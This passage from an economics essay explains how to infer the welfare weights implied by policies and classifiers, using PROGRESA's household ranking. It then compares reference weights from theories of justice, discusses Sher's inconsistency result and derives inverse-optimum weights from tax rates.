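Suppose that two households would gain 1 and 2, and that the policy ranks the one with the smaller gain first. With equal weights, the model gives this order a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e²), or 27%. If the first household has three times the weight of the second, the probability rises to 73%. Fitting the model to this pair alone would raise the first household's weight without limit, because a higher weight always makes the observed order more probable. With thousands of households, some pairs with the same traits are ranked in the opposite order, so the estimate settles at a weight that balances the two.

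The random error thus turns a set of bounds into a single number. PROGRESA's officials classified households as poor or not poor by income, fitted a formula that predicted this classification from easily observed traits, and changed a small number of cases after village meetings. Most of the "error" is therefore whatever the formula contains that five traits and three outcomes don't capture, rather than occasional slips in judging individual families. Assuming that this error is unrelated to traits and gains is convenient, but the way officials built the formula gives little reason to expect it.

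### Results for PROGRESA

The table shows the estimated coefficients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first column describes the ranking without taking gains into account. The other columns give utility weights, and those in the last column come from a survey of Mexican residents.

| | Priority in 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents' stated weight |
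|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) | 0.062 (0.005 to 0.196) | 0.065 (0.057 to 0.072) |
| Log income | −0.237 | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) | −0.072 (−0.109 to −0.039) | −0.071 (−0.270 to 0.129) |
| Household size | 0.116 | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) | 0.086 (0.075 to 0.096) | 0.015 (−0.018 to 0.048) |
| Age of head | −0.020 | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) | −0.001 (−0.004 to 0.002) | 0.004 (0.002 to 0.005) |
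| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) | −0.416 (−0.580 to −0.300) | −0.065 (−0.099 to −0.030) |

Being indigenous multiplied a household's priority by about 1.8 but its implied weight by only 0.84. Indigenous households gained so much more than others that a planner who weighted everyone equally would have ranked them even higher. Björkegren and colleagues simulate this planner's ranking and find that, relative to income, indigenous status matters about four times as much as in the actual ranking, while finishing middle school hardly matters. Under the simulated ranking, average consumption would have been 1.6% higher, with no real change in sickness or school attendance.

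The other weights stay close to the raw priorities. Each extra household member raises a household's weight by 11%, and having a household head who finished middle school lowers it by about half. Halving a household's income raises its weight by 14%.

This last figure is hard to interpret as a pure utility weight. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that 55% of the programme's value to the average household comes from the constant a, which includes the benefit of a looser budget. That benefit should be larger for poorer families, because a peso is worth more to them, but the model makes it the same for everyone. The income weight therefore probably includes some of the extra value of money to the poor.

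The estimated value of log consumption, b₁, is 6.07 (interval 4.04 to 7.19). Björkegren and colleagues read this as paternalism. A family that receives cash decides how much to spend and how much to save. If it has chosen well by its own standards, shifting a few pesos from saving to spending makes it no better off. A policymaker who deferred to families would therefore value the money itself and put no extra value on how they used it, so all three b's would be zero. The data strongly reject this. VoxDev's summary of the study, *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), suggests that the motive is a worry that parents spend too little on their children. The estimates for schooling and health are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. The interval for sick days runs from −0.52 to 0.56, and the one for missed school days only just excludes zero.

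### The 2003 score and the residents' survey

When the government expanded the programme in 2003, it changed the poverty score to give older and smaller households more priority. Under the new score the weight on indigenous households became slightly positive, and the extra weight on poorer households shrank by more than half.

In 2023 Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 Mexican residents how they would prioritise households for social assistance. Respondents chose between households as the amounts of money changed step by step, and the point at which they switched from one household to the other showed how they valued the two relative to each other. The residents' weights on income, household size and education had the same direction as the policy's, and the researchers describe the two sets of weights as similar, but the policy's coefficient was eleven times the residents' on education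 and seven times on household size. Residents also gave indigenous households a positive weight, unlike the 1999 score. By these estimates the 2003 score had already corrected that mismatch, though VoxDev presents it as one that policymakers could now correct.

Residents valued children's health more than they expected parents to, and more than the policy implied. A ranking based on residents' preferences would have done slightly better than the actual ranking on all three average outcomes. The survey is only a rough proxy for public opinion when the programme began, because it took place 26 years later.

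### How firm is the result for indigenous households?

The confidence interval for the indigenous weight lies entirely below zero. It reflects uncertainty in both steps, because the researchers repeated the whole procedure many times with the households randomly reweighted. But it does not reflect uncertainty about the choice of model, and several reasonable choices change the sign of the estimated weight.

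If the analyst knows only which households were eligible, not their full ranking, the weight becomes positive, with an interval that almost reaches zero. The weight also becomes positive if the analyst measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms. If the analyst leaves consumption out, the weights return to roughly the raw priorities.

An earlier draft, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021), reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated that indigenous households gained less than others, and that the ranking therefore gave them a higher weight. The coefficient was 0.116 (standard error 0.099), so it could easily have been zero. The draft used a larger sample of 13,438 households, measured consumption in pesos and relied mainly on a causal forest. Indigenous status had an importance score of 0.0 for all three outcomes, so the forest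 made almost no use of it when predicting gains.

The switch to logarithms may explain part of the reversal, since a given number of pesos is a larger proportional gain for a poorer household. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2025 version the weight stays well below the raw priority even with consumption in pesos. Causal forests don't seem to be the reason either, as they give results similar to the regression in that version. There is fairly good evidence that indigenous households' high ranking does not prove favouritism, but it is much less clear whether PROGRESA gave them a lower weight than others.

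### Conditions for identifying the weights

Even perfect data on gains would not be enough to separate weights from benefits. If every trait that affects a household's gain may also affect its weight, an analyst can set all the b's to zero and attribute the entire ranking to the weights, and no data could show that this is wrong. Björkegren and colleagues therefore need an exclusion restriction, which means that some trait must affect a household's gain but not its weight.

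The researchers use finer details of who lives in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or of men aged 55 and over. Suppose two families have the same income, size and type of head, but one is expected to gain more because of its mix of ages and sexes. If that family tends to rank higher, this is evidence that larger gains raise a household's priority. This comparison determines b₁, which determines how much of the priority for indigenous households can be explained by their larger gains. When the researchers fix b₁ at 1 instead of estimating it, the indigenous weight becomes positive.

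The estimates therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the mix of ages and sexes doesn't affect a family's weight. The researchers think it unlikely that policymakers cared about such details for their own sake. But PROGRESA's poverty score used household structure as one of its signs of poverty. If a certain mix of relatives signals need, and needy families also gain more, the estimates will wrongly imply that the policy values gains when it was responding to need. Björkegren and colleagues warn about this problem in general terms, and advise anyone who can't defend such an assumption to fix some of the parameters and estimate the rest. An assessor might use medical research to fix the value of each outcome, then solve for the weights.

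Gains must also differ between households. If everyone gained the same amount, the estimates would only describe the ranking. To value several outcomes separately, the analyst needs households that gain in different ways, some in health and others in consumption.

The method gives no value to outcomes that nobody measured. For example, PROGRESA families invested some of their transfers, which could raise their living standards for years, but none of the three outcomes captures this. If indigenous families invested more or less than others, their implied weight would be wrong.

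Correlated traits also make the weights hard to estimate. If a policy discriminates by race and the analyst leaves race out of the weights, the policy may appear to favor people based on income instead. If the analyst includes both traits and they are highly correlated, the estimates for both will be imprecise. Björkegren and colleagues recommend including any trait that might be a source of bias, even one that should play no part in the decision.

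A low implied weight can also result from a mistaken belief. If an official cares equally about everyone but underestimates what a group would gain, the official will rank that group too low, and the method will estimate a low weight for it. The researchers see this as useful because the official can correct the ranking after seeing the result. However, it also makes an implied weight poor evidence of anyone's intentions.

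Finally, the trial should include people whom the policy would refuse. About 14% of the ranked households were ineligible for PROGRESA, and the researchers had to assume that these households' gains followed the same pattern as those of eligible households. Dropping the ineligible households changes the results little, but the extrapolation would be far larger for a lender that refuses most applicants.

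### Weights needed to justify a rule

Other economists have used trial data to work out what weights would justify a proposed rule. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studies a charity in Kenya that gave cash to poor rural households. The grants were about $1,000 each and the trial covered 653 villages, according to *Targeting impact versus deprivation*, a project description from NSC, a Swedish supercomputing centre. The researchers predicted which households would be poorest and which would gain most, then solved for the social welfare function that would justify giving the money to the poorest. They found that the planner's preferences would have to be extremely redistributive. In an earlier version (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022), they note that a planner with simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion.

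Dalla-Zuanna and Liu (2025), in *Using the MVPF to Allocate Treatment Under Imperfect Compliance and Supply-Side Constraints*, compare two American programmes, Head Start for preschool children and Job Corps for young adults. They find that only substantially higher weights on the young would justify funding Head Start alone. Neither study fits a ranking in the way Björkegren and colleagues do. The two studies show that an analyst can test a rule before anyone adopts it, and can do so without an exclusion restriction if the value of each outcome is settled beforehand.

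### Auditing a lender or a university without a trial

Banks and universities rarely run trials of their own decisions. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* notes that an evaluator must either control the policy or estimate what would have happened under a different one. Controlling the policy is more reliable. A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and a university could hold a lottery for its last few places. The auditor would then have to follow both the people selected at random and those turned away for long enough to see how their incomes, debts or careers turned out. Repayment records are not enough because they contain little information about how the loans affected people's lives.

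The second option is to compare accepted and refused applicants who have similar observed traits. This is common practice. Rehill (2024), in *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?*, reviewed 133 papers and found that researchers generally relied on observed traits to identify effects, and only in some cases on experiments. For the comparison to be valid, the auditor must observe every trait that affects both the decision and the later outcome, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of either decision. A classifier with a fixed threshold breaks the second condition, since nobody below the threshold gets a loan. The auditor might work around this by pooling several banks with different thresholds, or by comparing applicants just above and just below one threshold. The threshold comparison measures the effect of a loan only for borderline applicants, who may gain much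 more or less than the rest.

Björkegren and colleagues also mention using estimates from studies of similar programmes. This is cheap, but the estimates would need to show how gains vary between people, and many studies report only an average gain.

A classifier is easier to audit than a government programme in one respect, because it gives every applicant a score. Simulations by Björkegren and colleagues suggest that once the gains are well estimated, adding more ranked people makes the weights considerably more precise, and a large bank scores many applicants. VoxDev suggests that civil society groups could carry out such audits without a policymaker's permission. That is realistic when the scoring formula and the trial data are public, but banks usually keep their scores private.

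The auditor would also have to adjust the model. PROGRESA's transfers were nearly the same size for every household in the sample, but loans vary in size, so the model would have to account for this. At a university, admitting one student can affect classmates. Applicants may also manipulate a trait that the classifier uses, and a designer who expects this may give the trait less influence for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare.

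A bank also selects people by how likely they are to repay, which is different from how much they would gain. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that for such private decision-makers, an analyst could replace the gain with the predicted outcome, such as an employee's performance. The resulting weights would show whom the bank favours beyond what its interest in repayment explains. This is a useful test for discrimination, but it leaves out how much borrowers gain from a loan. To estimate weights on borrowers' welfare, the auditor has to keep the gains in the model, and the exclusion restriction is then harder to defend. A steady job, for example, may raise both the chance of repayment and the benefit of a loan. A classifier trained only on repayment would rank people with steady jobs first, and the auditor would wrongly infer that it favours them because they gain more.

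## Reference weights from theories of justice

An auditor who has estimated a lender's implied weights still has to say what weights a fair lender would have. Philosophers and economists have proposed several very different answers. The table applies some of them to four people whose after-tax incomes range from $20,000 to $160,000. Each row gives each person's percentage of the total weight. Utility is again the logarithm of income.

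| | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax paid | $4,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $48,000 |
| Family they grew up in | poor | well-off | poor | well-off |
| Utilitarian, utility weights | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Utilitarian, dollar weights | 53 | 27 | 13 | 7 |
| Prioritarian, utility weights | 39 | 26 | 19 | 16 |
| Prioritarian, dollar weights | 66 | 22 | 8 | 3 |
| Maximin, utility and dollar weights | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
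| Libertarian, dollar weights | 5 | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Equality of opportunity, dollar weights | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Poverty alleviation, dollar weights | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin weights

With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a person on $20,000 as to a person on $160,000, so a utilitarian's dollar weights fall steeply as income rises (this is the power formula with η = 1). Saez and Stantcheva point to consequences that many people would reject. If taxes had no effect on earnings, a utilitarian government would take all income and share it out equally, even if utility curved only slightly. It would also give more money to people who get more enjoyment from spending it.

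Prioritarians go further in favour of the badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines their view as one on which gains and losses in well-being count for more when they affect people at lower levels of well-being. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, has worked this out in detail for public policy. He favours a version in which the planner maximises

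W = Σ uᵢ^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), so that person i's utility weight is uᵢ^(−γ)

where γ (gamma) is the strength of the priority. When γ = 1, the sum becomes Σ ln uᵢ and the weight is 1/uᵢ.

The formula uses a power of utility, so it needs a zero point, the level that counts as no utility. The table uses γ = 1 and puts the zero point at an income of $5,000. The four people's utilities are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4 : 5, and the poorest person's utility counts 2.5 times as much as the richest person's. If the zero point were $10,000, the ratio would be 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 and the poorest person's utility would count 4 times as much. The moral argument for priority doesn't determine which zero point is right, and the formula doesn't work for anyone below it. An assessor who uses prioritarian reference weights should therefore report them for several values of both γ and the zero point.

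Risk causes a further difficulty. Voorhoeve's *Adler*, a review of Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, explains that Adler's planner maximises the expected sum of transformed utilities, transforming a person's utility in each possible outcome before taking the average. The earlier applicant with $20,000 would gain $5,000 from a loan if all went well and lose $5,000 on default, which has a 40% chance. The loan raises this applicant's expected utility by 0.019, so a self-interested applicant would accept it. With the table's assumptions, however, it lowers the expected value of the prioritarian sum by about 0.003, and the planner refuses it, because the loss would come at a level where utility counts for more.

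No positive weight on the applicant's expected benefit can reproduce that refusal. Utilitarian weights can be multiplied by expected benefits, but for risky loans an assessor has to apply prioritarian weights to the benefit in each possible outcome.

The Rawlsian rule, which economists call maximin, puts all the weight on whoever is worst off. If the planner gives the person on $20,000 another $25,000, only the first $20,000 counts, because after that the person on $40,000 is worst off. Rawls himself wrote about social primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than utility.

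Maximin weights are awkward for judging a classifier because the worst-off people in a society seldom apply for bank loans. If none of them applies, every applicant has a weight of zero and all allocations are equally good. The usual fix is leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Under leximin, the bank should lend to the worst-off applicant whom a loan would help at all, even if the loan would help a slightly better-off applicant a thousand times as much.

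### Weights set directly on dollars

In all three theories, the planner derives the dollar weights from utility. Saez and Stantcheva instead start with the dollar weights, which they write gᵢ. These weights can reflect things outside utility, such as family background. They can also leave out things that affect utility, such as a taste for leisure, if society sees no reason to compensate people for them.

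They use the weights to test small reforms. A reform that leaves the government's budget unchanged is good if

Σ gᵢ × (person i's gain in dollars) > 0

with losses counted as negative gains. A tax system is optimal when no small reform passes the test. As long as no weight is negative, such a system also satisfies a local version of the Pareto principle, in that no small reform could make everyone better off.

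Suppose the government taxes the person on $160,000 another $300 and gives $100 to each of the others. The weighted sum is about +$73 with the utilitarian dollar weights in the table, so the reform is good under those weights. The sum is −$140 with the libertarian weights and +$100 with the equality-of-opportunity weights.

These sums assume that nobody changes how much they earn. If the richest person worked less because of the tax, the reform would raise less than $300 and the government would have less to hand out. But the shorter hours need no separate entry in the sum, because people who have already chosen the hours that suit them best lose almost nothing from a small change.

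The restriction to small changes matters more for a classifier than for a tax. A loan that leaves someone on $20,000 better off by $5,000 is a large change for that person. With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar to them falls by a fifth over the course of that gain, so an assessor who applies the starting weight to every dollar will overstate what the loan is worth.

### Libertarian, poverty and horizontal-equity weights

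Libertarians hold that people are entitled to what they earn. Saez and Stantcheva represent this with a weight that rises with the tax a person has paid, so those who have paid the most have the strongest claim to the next dollar. The table makes the weight proportional to tax. If incomes are fixed, no further reform passes the test once everyone pays the same amount, so the marginal tax rate is zero. Intermediate views can be represented by a weight that falls with (income after tax − α × tax paid), which makes the best marginal rate 1/(1 + α). This rate is 100% when α is zero, the utilitarian case, and 50% when α is 1.

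To represent a concern with poverty, Saez and Stantcheva give everyone below the poverty line the same weight and everyone above it none. With the poverty line at $25,000, the result in the table is the same as under maximin, since only one person is poor. If there were a second poor person on $10,000, maximin would give that person all the weight, while the poverty weights would divide it equally between the two.

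Ravi Kanbur, Michael Keen and Matti Tuomala found that a government minimising the poverty gap (the money needed to lift everyone to the poverty line) would subsidise extra work by the lowest earners, because the gap leaves out the effort of working. Saez and Stantcheva observe that trimming the subsidy would then make these workers better off and save public money. Weights on people's gains avoid this mistake because they count that effort.

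If the government cares only about the number of poor people, all the weight is exactly at the poverty line, and the best policy is a wage subsidy that pushes people just over it. A designer who judged an aid-allocating classifier by the number of households it lifted out of poverty would likewise pass over the poorest in favour of those just below the line.

Horizontal equity is the principle that people with the same ability to pay should pay the same tax. Suppose that one of two groups, otherwise alike, cuts its earnings more when taxes rise. A utilitarian would tax this group less. Saez and Stantcheva instead give both groups equal weight when their tax rates are equal, and put all the weight on the more heavily taxed group when the rates differ. They also have to let the weights depend on the reform. If a reform would make equal rates unequal, all the weight goes to the group whose rate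 would be higher.

With these weights, unequal tax rates are acceptable only if the more heavily taxed group benefits. Suppose revenue from the group that responds more strongly to taxes peaks at a rate of 50%. If a common rate of 40% raises enough money, the government must keep it. If the common rate would have to be 55%, cutting the more responsive group's rate to 50% raises more money, so the other group's rate can fall too. A lender following the same principle could set a stricter threshold for one group only if that group ended up better off than under a common threshold. The table can't include these weights because they are defined only for a specific proposed reform.

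### Equality of opportunity, with American figures

Under John Roemer's theory of equality of opportunity, people are responsible for how their income compares with that of others from the same kind of family, but not for the family they grew up in. The theory therefore implies that society should compensate people for a disadvantaged family background and leave the remaining differences in income alone.

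In the table, the people on $20,000 and $80,000 come from poor families, and those on $40,000 and $160,000 from well-off ones. Saez and Stantcheva compare people who hold the same rank within their own background. The lower earners from each background have $20,000 and $40,000, which average $30,000. The higher earners have $80,000 and $160,000, which average $120,000. Anyone at or below the average for their rank gets a weight of one, and anyone above it gets zero. The people on $20,000 and $80,000 therefore get all the weight, and the person on $40,000 gets none.

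These two people have equal dollar weights, but a dollar does the poorer one four times as much good, so the utility of the richer one, on $80,000, must count four times as much. Saez and Stantcheva show that one can always convert dollar weights into utility weights at a given optimum, but must redo the conversion whenever the income distribution changes.

A tax authority can see people's incomes but not their upbringings, so it can only use the average weight at each income. With two backgrounds, this average depends on the share of people at that income who come from poor families. Saez and Stantcheva took these shares from a study by Raj Chetty and colleagues, which measured the incomes of Americans born in 1980 and 1981 when they were about 30. They counted a family as poor if the parents had incomes in the bottom half of the distribution. The next table converts their figures into average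 dollar weights for each income band, scaled so that the population average is 1.

| Income band | Share from poor families | Equality of opportunity | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 67% | 1.34 | 1.62 |
| 25th to 50th percentile | 58% | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 44% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 75th to 90th percentile | 35% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 24% | 0.49 | 0.27 |
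| Top 1% | 17% | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The weights fall with income in both columns, the utilitarian weights because a dollar does less good at higher incomes and the equality-of-opportunity weights because people from poor families are less common there. The equality-of-opportunity weights fall much more slowly. Under them, a dollar in the bottom quarter counts about 4 times as much as a dollar in the top 1%, compared with about 21 times under the utilitarian weights.

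The weights stop falling at the very top, because people from poor families are about as common in the top 0.1% as in the top 1%. Saez and Stantcheva calculate a top marginal tax rate of 47% with these weights and 57% with utilitarian weights, but they call the simulations illustrative at best.

An assessor could use the middle column directly as a set of reference weights, which makes it one of the more practical results in this literature. The weights are rough, because a family just below the median counts as poor and one just above it as well-off, and because many future high earners have only just started work at 30. In a country with less social mobility, the weights would fall faster.

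### Compensation and responsibility

Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet also separate circumstances from choices, but they derive their weights from axioms, which are explicit conditions that a fair ranking must satisfy. Under the compensation axiom, it is good to redistribute from a more skilled person to a less skilled one if they have the same preferences. Under the responsibility axiom, there is no reason to redistribute between people who have the same skills and differ only in how much they like to work.

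Suppose that four people can each work as many hours as they like, and that each would work the same hours at either wage.

| | Hourly wage | Hours a year | Earnings | Earnings if the wage were $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $10 | 2,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Ben | $10 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cat | $20 | 2,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Dan | $20 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

Ann and Cat have the same taste for work, so full compensation would move $10,000 from Cat to Ann, leaving each with $30,000. Ben and Dan also share a taste for work, so full compensation would move $5,000 from Dan to Ben, leaving each with $15,000. But Ann and Ben have the same wage, so responsibility requires that they receive the same transfer. Full compensation would give Ann $5,000 more than Ben, so the two ideals can't both be fully satisfied.

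Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Fair Income Tax*, therefore weaken the demands. They combine a limited version of the transfer principle with the condition that there should be no redistribution when everyone has the same skills. From these they derive a simple rule for comparing income taxes, under which the better tax is the one whose highest average rate on low incomes is lower.

In related work, they measure how well off people are in a way that reflects both ideas. Their measure is the lump sum that, together with the lowest wage in the economy, would leave a person exactly as well off as now. For Ann and Ben the sum is zero, since they already earn the lowest wage. For Dan it is $10,000 and for Cat $20,000, the differences between the last two columns. By this measure, Ben is as well off as Ann although he has half her income, and Dan is better off than Ann although their incomes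 are the same.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet then give priority to whoever is worst off by this measure. Saez and Stantcheva translate the result into dollar weights. Cat and Dan have a weight of zero, and the low-wage person with the smaller government transfer has all the weight. If Ann received $3,000 and Ben $4,000, Ann would have all the weight until their transfers were equal.

A government that observes only earnings can't tell Ann from Dan. The best it can do is give the same grant to everyone who earns no more than a full-time worker on the lowest wage, leave extra earnings in that range untaxed, and set the revenue-maximising tax above that range.

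The approach depends on treating working hours as a choice. Ben might work half-time because he likes fishing, or because he has a bad back. If his back is the reason, most people would want to compensate him. Saez and Stantcheva note that society may reasonably treat the same reluctance to work differently depending on its cause. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018), in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, acknowledge that principles like these only sometimes give weights for income ranges directly. In general, someone first has to choose a measure of utility that makes the right comparisons between people.

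### Sher's inconsistency result

Saez and Stantcheva's weights are not derived from an overall measure of social welfare, so they only rank small changes around an existing policy. Sher (2021) proved in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024) that these small comparisons can contradict each other when linked together.

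One of his examples, with dollar amounts added here, uses libertarian weights. Groups A and B are the same size and consist of identical people. Each person would earn $20,000 if extra earnings were untaxed, and finds the work as bad as losing $10,000. Under policy 1, everyone in A pays a fixed tax of $10,000 and works. Everyone in B faces a 100% tax on earnings, so nobody in B works or pays any tax. Counting the work as a $10,000 loss, everyone in both groups ends up with zero. Policy 2 swaps the two groups' taxes.

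The government can move gradually from policy 1 to policy 2 by raising the tax rate on A's earnings from 0 to 100% and lowering B's from 100% to 0. At each step it adjusts the fixed taxes so that everyone stays as well off as before. Sher keeps revenue constant by setting B's rate at √(1 − τ²) when A's rate is τ. Since nobody gains or loses, every step is neutral under the reform test, whatever the weights. The two policies must therefore rank equally.

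Now consider taking $1 from each person in B and giving $1 to each person in A. Under policy 1, the people in A pay all the tax and have the higher libertarian weight, so this transfer is an improvement. Under policy 2, the people in B pay all the tax, so the same transfer makes things worse. But everyone is equally well off under policy 1 with the transfer and policy 2 with the transfer, so by the earlier argument these two rank equally as well. Writing > for "better than" and = for "as good as",

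policy 2 > policy 2 with transfer = policy 1 with transfer > policy 1 = policy 2

The weights imply that Policy 2 is better than itself, because a person's tax bill, and therefore their weight, can change while their utility stays the same.

Sher's general theorem is that the weights avoid such cycles, and so are consistent, if and only if a person's weight stays the same whenever their utility does, a property he calls structural utilitarianism. The weights then come from a social welfare function of the form Σ Fᵢ(uᵢ), where each Fᵢ is an increasing function that may differ from person to person. Sher proves this for people whose working hours don't depend on lump sums of money, and conjectures that something similar holds more generally.

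The condition allows more than ordinary utilitarianism, because Fᵢ can depend on any fixed trait. Weights based only on whether someone grew up in a poor family satisfy the condition, since no tax can change that. Poverty weights violate it, because a person can fall below the poverty line by working less and be no worse off.

Defenders of the weights can reply that the weights were meant only for judging small reforms around the current system. Sher answers that anyone who finds the current system inadequate will examine others, and that a rule linking weights to people's characteristics already implies comparisons among many policies. His proof also shows that cycles can occur among policies that are arbitrarily close together, which seems to me the most damaging point.

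Another reply is that people's own views about fairness may be inconsistent, in which case weights that describe those views will be too. Sher grants that few people rank tax policies completely and consistently. But he objects that a libertarian who did could not express that ranking with these weights, because the weights would contradict it somewhere.

One could also give up the Pareto principle. In the example, the policies rank equally only because everyone is equally well off under both. A libertarian might insist that who pays the tax matters in itself, even when it affects nobody's utility. Sher prefers to give up the principle, and thinks that people who take fairness or rights seriously should sometimes accept a policy that leaves everyone slightly worse off. Fleurbaey and Maniquet keep both consistency and the Pareto principle by putting their ideas of fairness into the measure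 of utility, but fairness can then never matter when nobody's utility changes.

Inconsistency in the weights is probably less of a problem for a classifier than for a tax system. Sher shows that libertarian weights are consistent if incomes are fixed, because a person's tax bill and utility then always move together. An assessor who takes applicants' incomes and behaviour as given is in a similar position. The problem returns if people respond to the classifier, for example by working longer hours to qualify for a loan. A lender that revised its classifier in small steps, each of which passed the reform test, could then end up with one that the same test ranks below the original.

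### What an assessor has to know about each person

The theories also differ in the facts they require, and a typical lender's records contain only some of them.

| Weights | What the assessor has to know | Is it in a lender's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Income or wealth, household size | Mostly |
| Prioritarian | Overall level of well-being, including health | Only income, as a rough stand-in |
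| Maximin | Who is worst off in the whole population | No, the data cover only applicants |
| Libertarian | Tax paid | Seldom, but income gives an estimate |
| Poverty alleviation | Income after tax, household size | Mostly |
| Horizontal equity | Group membership, and how each group would fare under equal treatment | Often neither |
| Equality of opportunity | Parents' income or a similar measure of background | Almost never |
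| Fleurbaey and Maniquet | Hourly wage, hours, and the reason for the hours | Income, but rarely the rest |

An assessor can sometimes use a theory even when the data lack a fact it depends on. Saez and Stantcheva let weights depend on things the government can't observe, then average them over people whom the tax system treats alike. An assessor can do the same for people whose inputs to the classifier are identical. If 60% of the people with a certain income, job and postcode grew up in the poorer half of families, their average equality-of-opportunity weight is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A classifier usually uses many more features than an income tax, so these averages can be finer than those in the American table.

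To calculate them, the assessor needs a second set of data that links the same features to family background. Even then, loan applicants may differ from the general population. Someone who earns $80,000 and has wealthy parents may borrow from them instead of a bank, so a larger share of applicants at that income would come from poor families than in the national data.

Averaging helps less when the missing fact is what someone would have done in other circumstances. Saez and Stantcheva give an example from the debate over welfare benefits. Many people think that those who can't work deserve support, and that those who would work if benefits were lower do not. Giving the second group a weight of zero expresses this view. Utilitarian weights can't be zero for that group alone, because they depend only on how much an unemployed person has to live on. But two unemployed applicants with identical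 records may belong to different groups. An assessor could estimate the size of each group from studies of how employment changes when benefits change, but could not tell which applicants belong to which.

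## Reference weights from taxes and public policy

An income tax sets how much a government takes from people at each level of income. Economists have used the inverse-optimum method to work backwards from such policies to the dollar weights that would justify them, much as Hu and Chen do with a classifier. They assume that the existing policy is the best one available to the government, then solve for the weights that would make it so. Some governments also write weights into the guidance that officials follow when they appraise spending or regulation.

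### Working back from the top tax rate

Suppose a government taxes income above $400,000 at 42.5%, and the people above that threshold earn $1.2 million on average. The government is considering raising the rate by one percentage point.

If nobody changed their behaviour, the average top earner would pay another 1% of $800,000, or $8,000. But top earners would keep 56.5 cents of each extra dollar instead of 57.5, a fall of 1.74%, and might report less income. If reported income falls by 0.25% for each 1% fall in the share they keep, the average top earner reports about $5,200 less, and the government loses 42.5% of that, or $2,200. Its net gain is $5,800.

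The top earner loses $8,000, since a small change in working hours again adds almost nothing to the loss. If the existing tax rate is optimal, the small rise must leave social welfare unchanged, so the earner's $8,000 loss and the government's $5,800 gain have the same social value. A dollar of revenue is worth 1 if the government shares it equally among the whole population and the average dollar weight is 1. A dollar to a top earner must therefore have a weight of 5,800/8,000, or about 0.72.

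In general,

g = 1 − a × e × τ/(1 − τ)

where

- g is the average dollar weight on people above the threshold, relative to a population average of 1
- τ (tau) is the marginal tax rate above the threshold
- e is the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%
- a is the tail parameter, the average income above the threshold divided by the gap between that average and the threshold (here 1.2 million/0.8 million = 1.5)

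Top American earners paid a combined federal and state tax rate of roughly 42.5% around 2010, and 1.5 is a common figure for a in the United States. Economists can observe the tax rate and a fairly well, but they disagree about e. The table shows how much the implied welfare weight depends on e when a = 1.5.

| e | Weight if the top rate is 42.5% | Weight if the top rate is 60% | Rate at which revenue peaks |
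|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.13 | 57% |
| 1 | −0.11 | −1.25 | 40% |

A higher e implies a lower weight on top earners. If they respond strongly to taxes, each rise in the rate brings in little money, so a government that keeps the rate high anyway must place little weight on their losses. If a lender's decisions implied a weight of 0.6 on top earners, an assessor using an e of 0.25 would conclude that the lender gives them less weight than the tax system does, while an assessor using 0.5 would conclude that it gives them more.

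One problem with e is that it counts every change in reported income, whatever the reason. A surgeon who sees fewer patients and a law partner who moves a bonus into next year both report less income this year, but the government will still tax the partner's bonus later. The formula treats the two cases alike, so it overstates the revenue lost from the partner. The government can also lower e by closing loopholes, so e depends partly on policy and is not a fixed trait of top earners.

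The formula can also convert a weight into a tax rate. Saez and Stantcheva's equality-of-opportunity weights assign 0.34 to the top 1%. With e = 0.5 and a = 1.5, this gives a top rate of 47%, as they also calculated.

### Weights at every level of income

The same reasoning applies lower down the income scale to the cost to a government of giving someone an extra dollar. Suppose it pays $1,000 to people who earn about $20,000, and phases the payment in just below that income and out just above it. Some people just below will earn a little more to qualify and so pay more tax, while some just above will earn a little less and pay less tax. At low incomes, total earnings are larger just above such a band than just below it, so the government loses more tax than it gains and the payment costs more than $1,000. At high incomes the reverse is true, and a payment costs less than its face value.

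A government that has set its taxes optimally pays each group until the group's dollar weight equals the cost of giving it another dollar. If a dollar to the poor costs $1.20 and a dollar to the rich costs $0.70, their dollar weights must be 1.2 and 0.7.

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, estimated these costs from all American income tax returns. In the resulting weights, a dollar to the poor counts roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich. He applied the weights to changes in the income distribution and found that rising inequality makes American economic growth 15–20% lower than the GDP figures suggest. He also used them to compare countries, and found that the United States could not reproduce the income distribution of Austria or the Netherlands, although its national income per person is higher.

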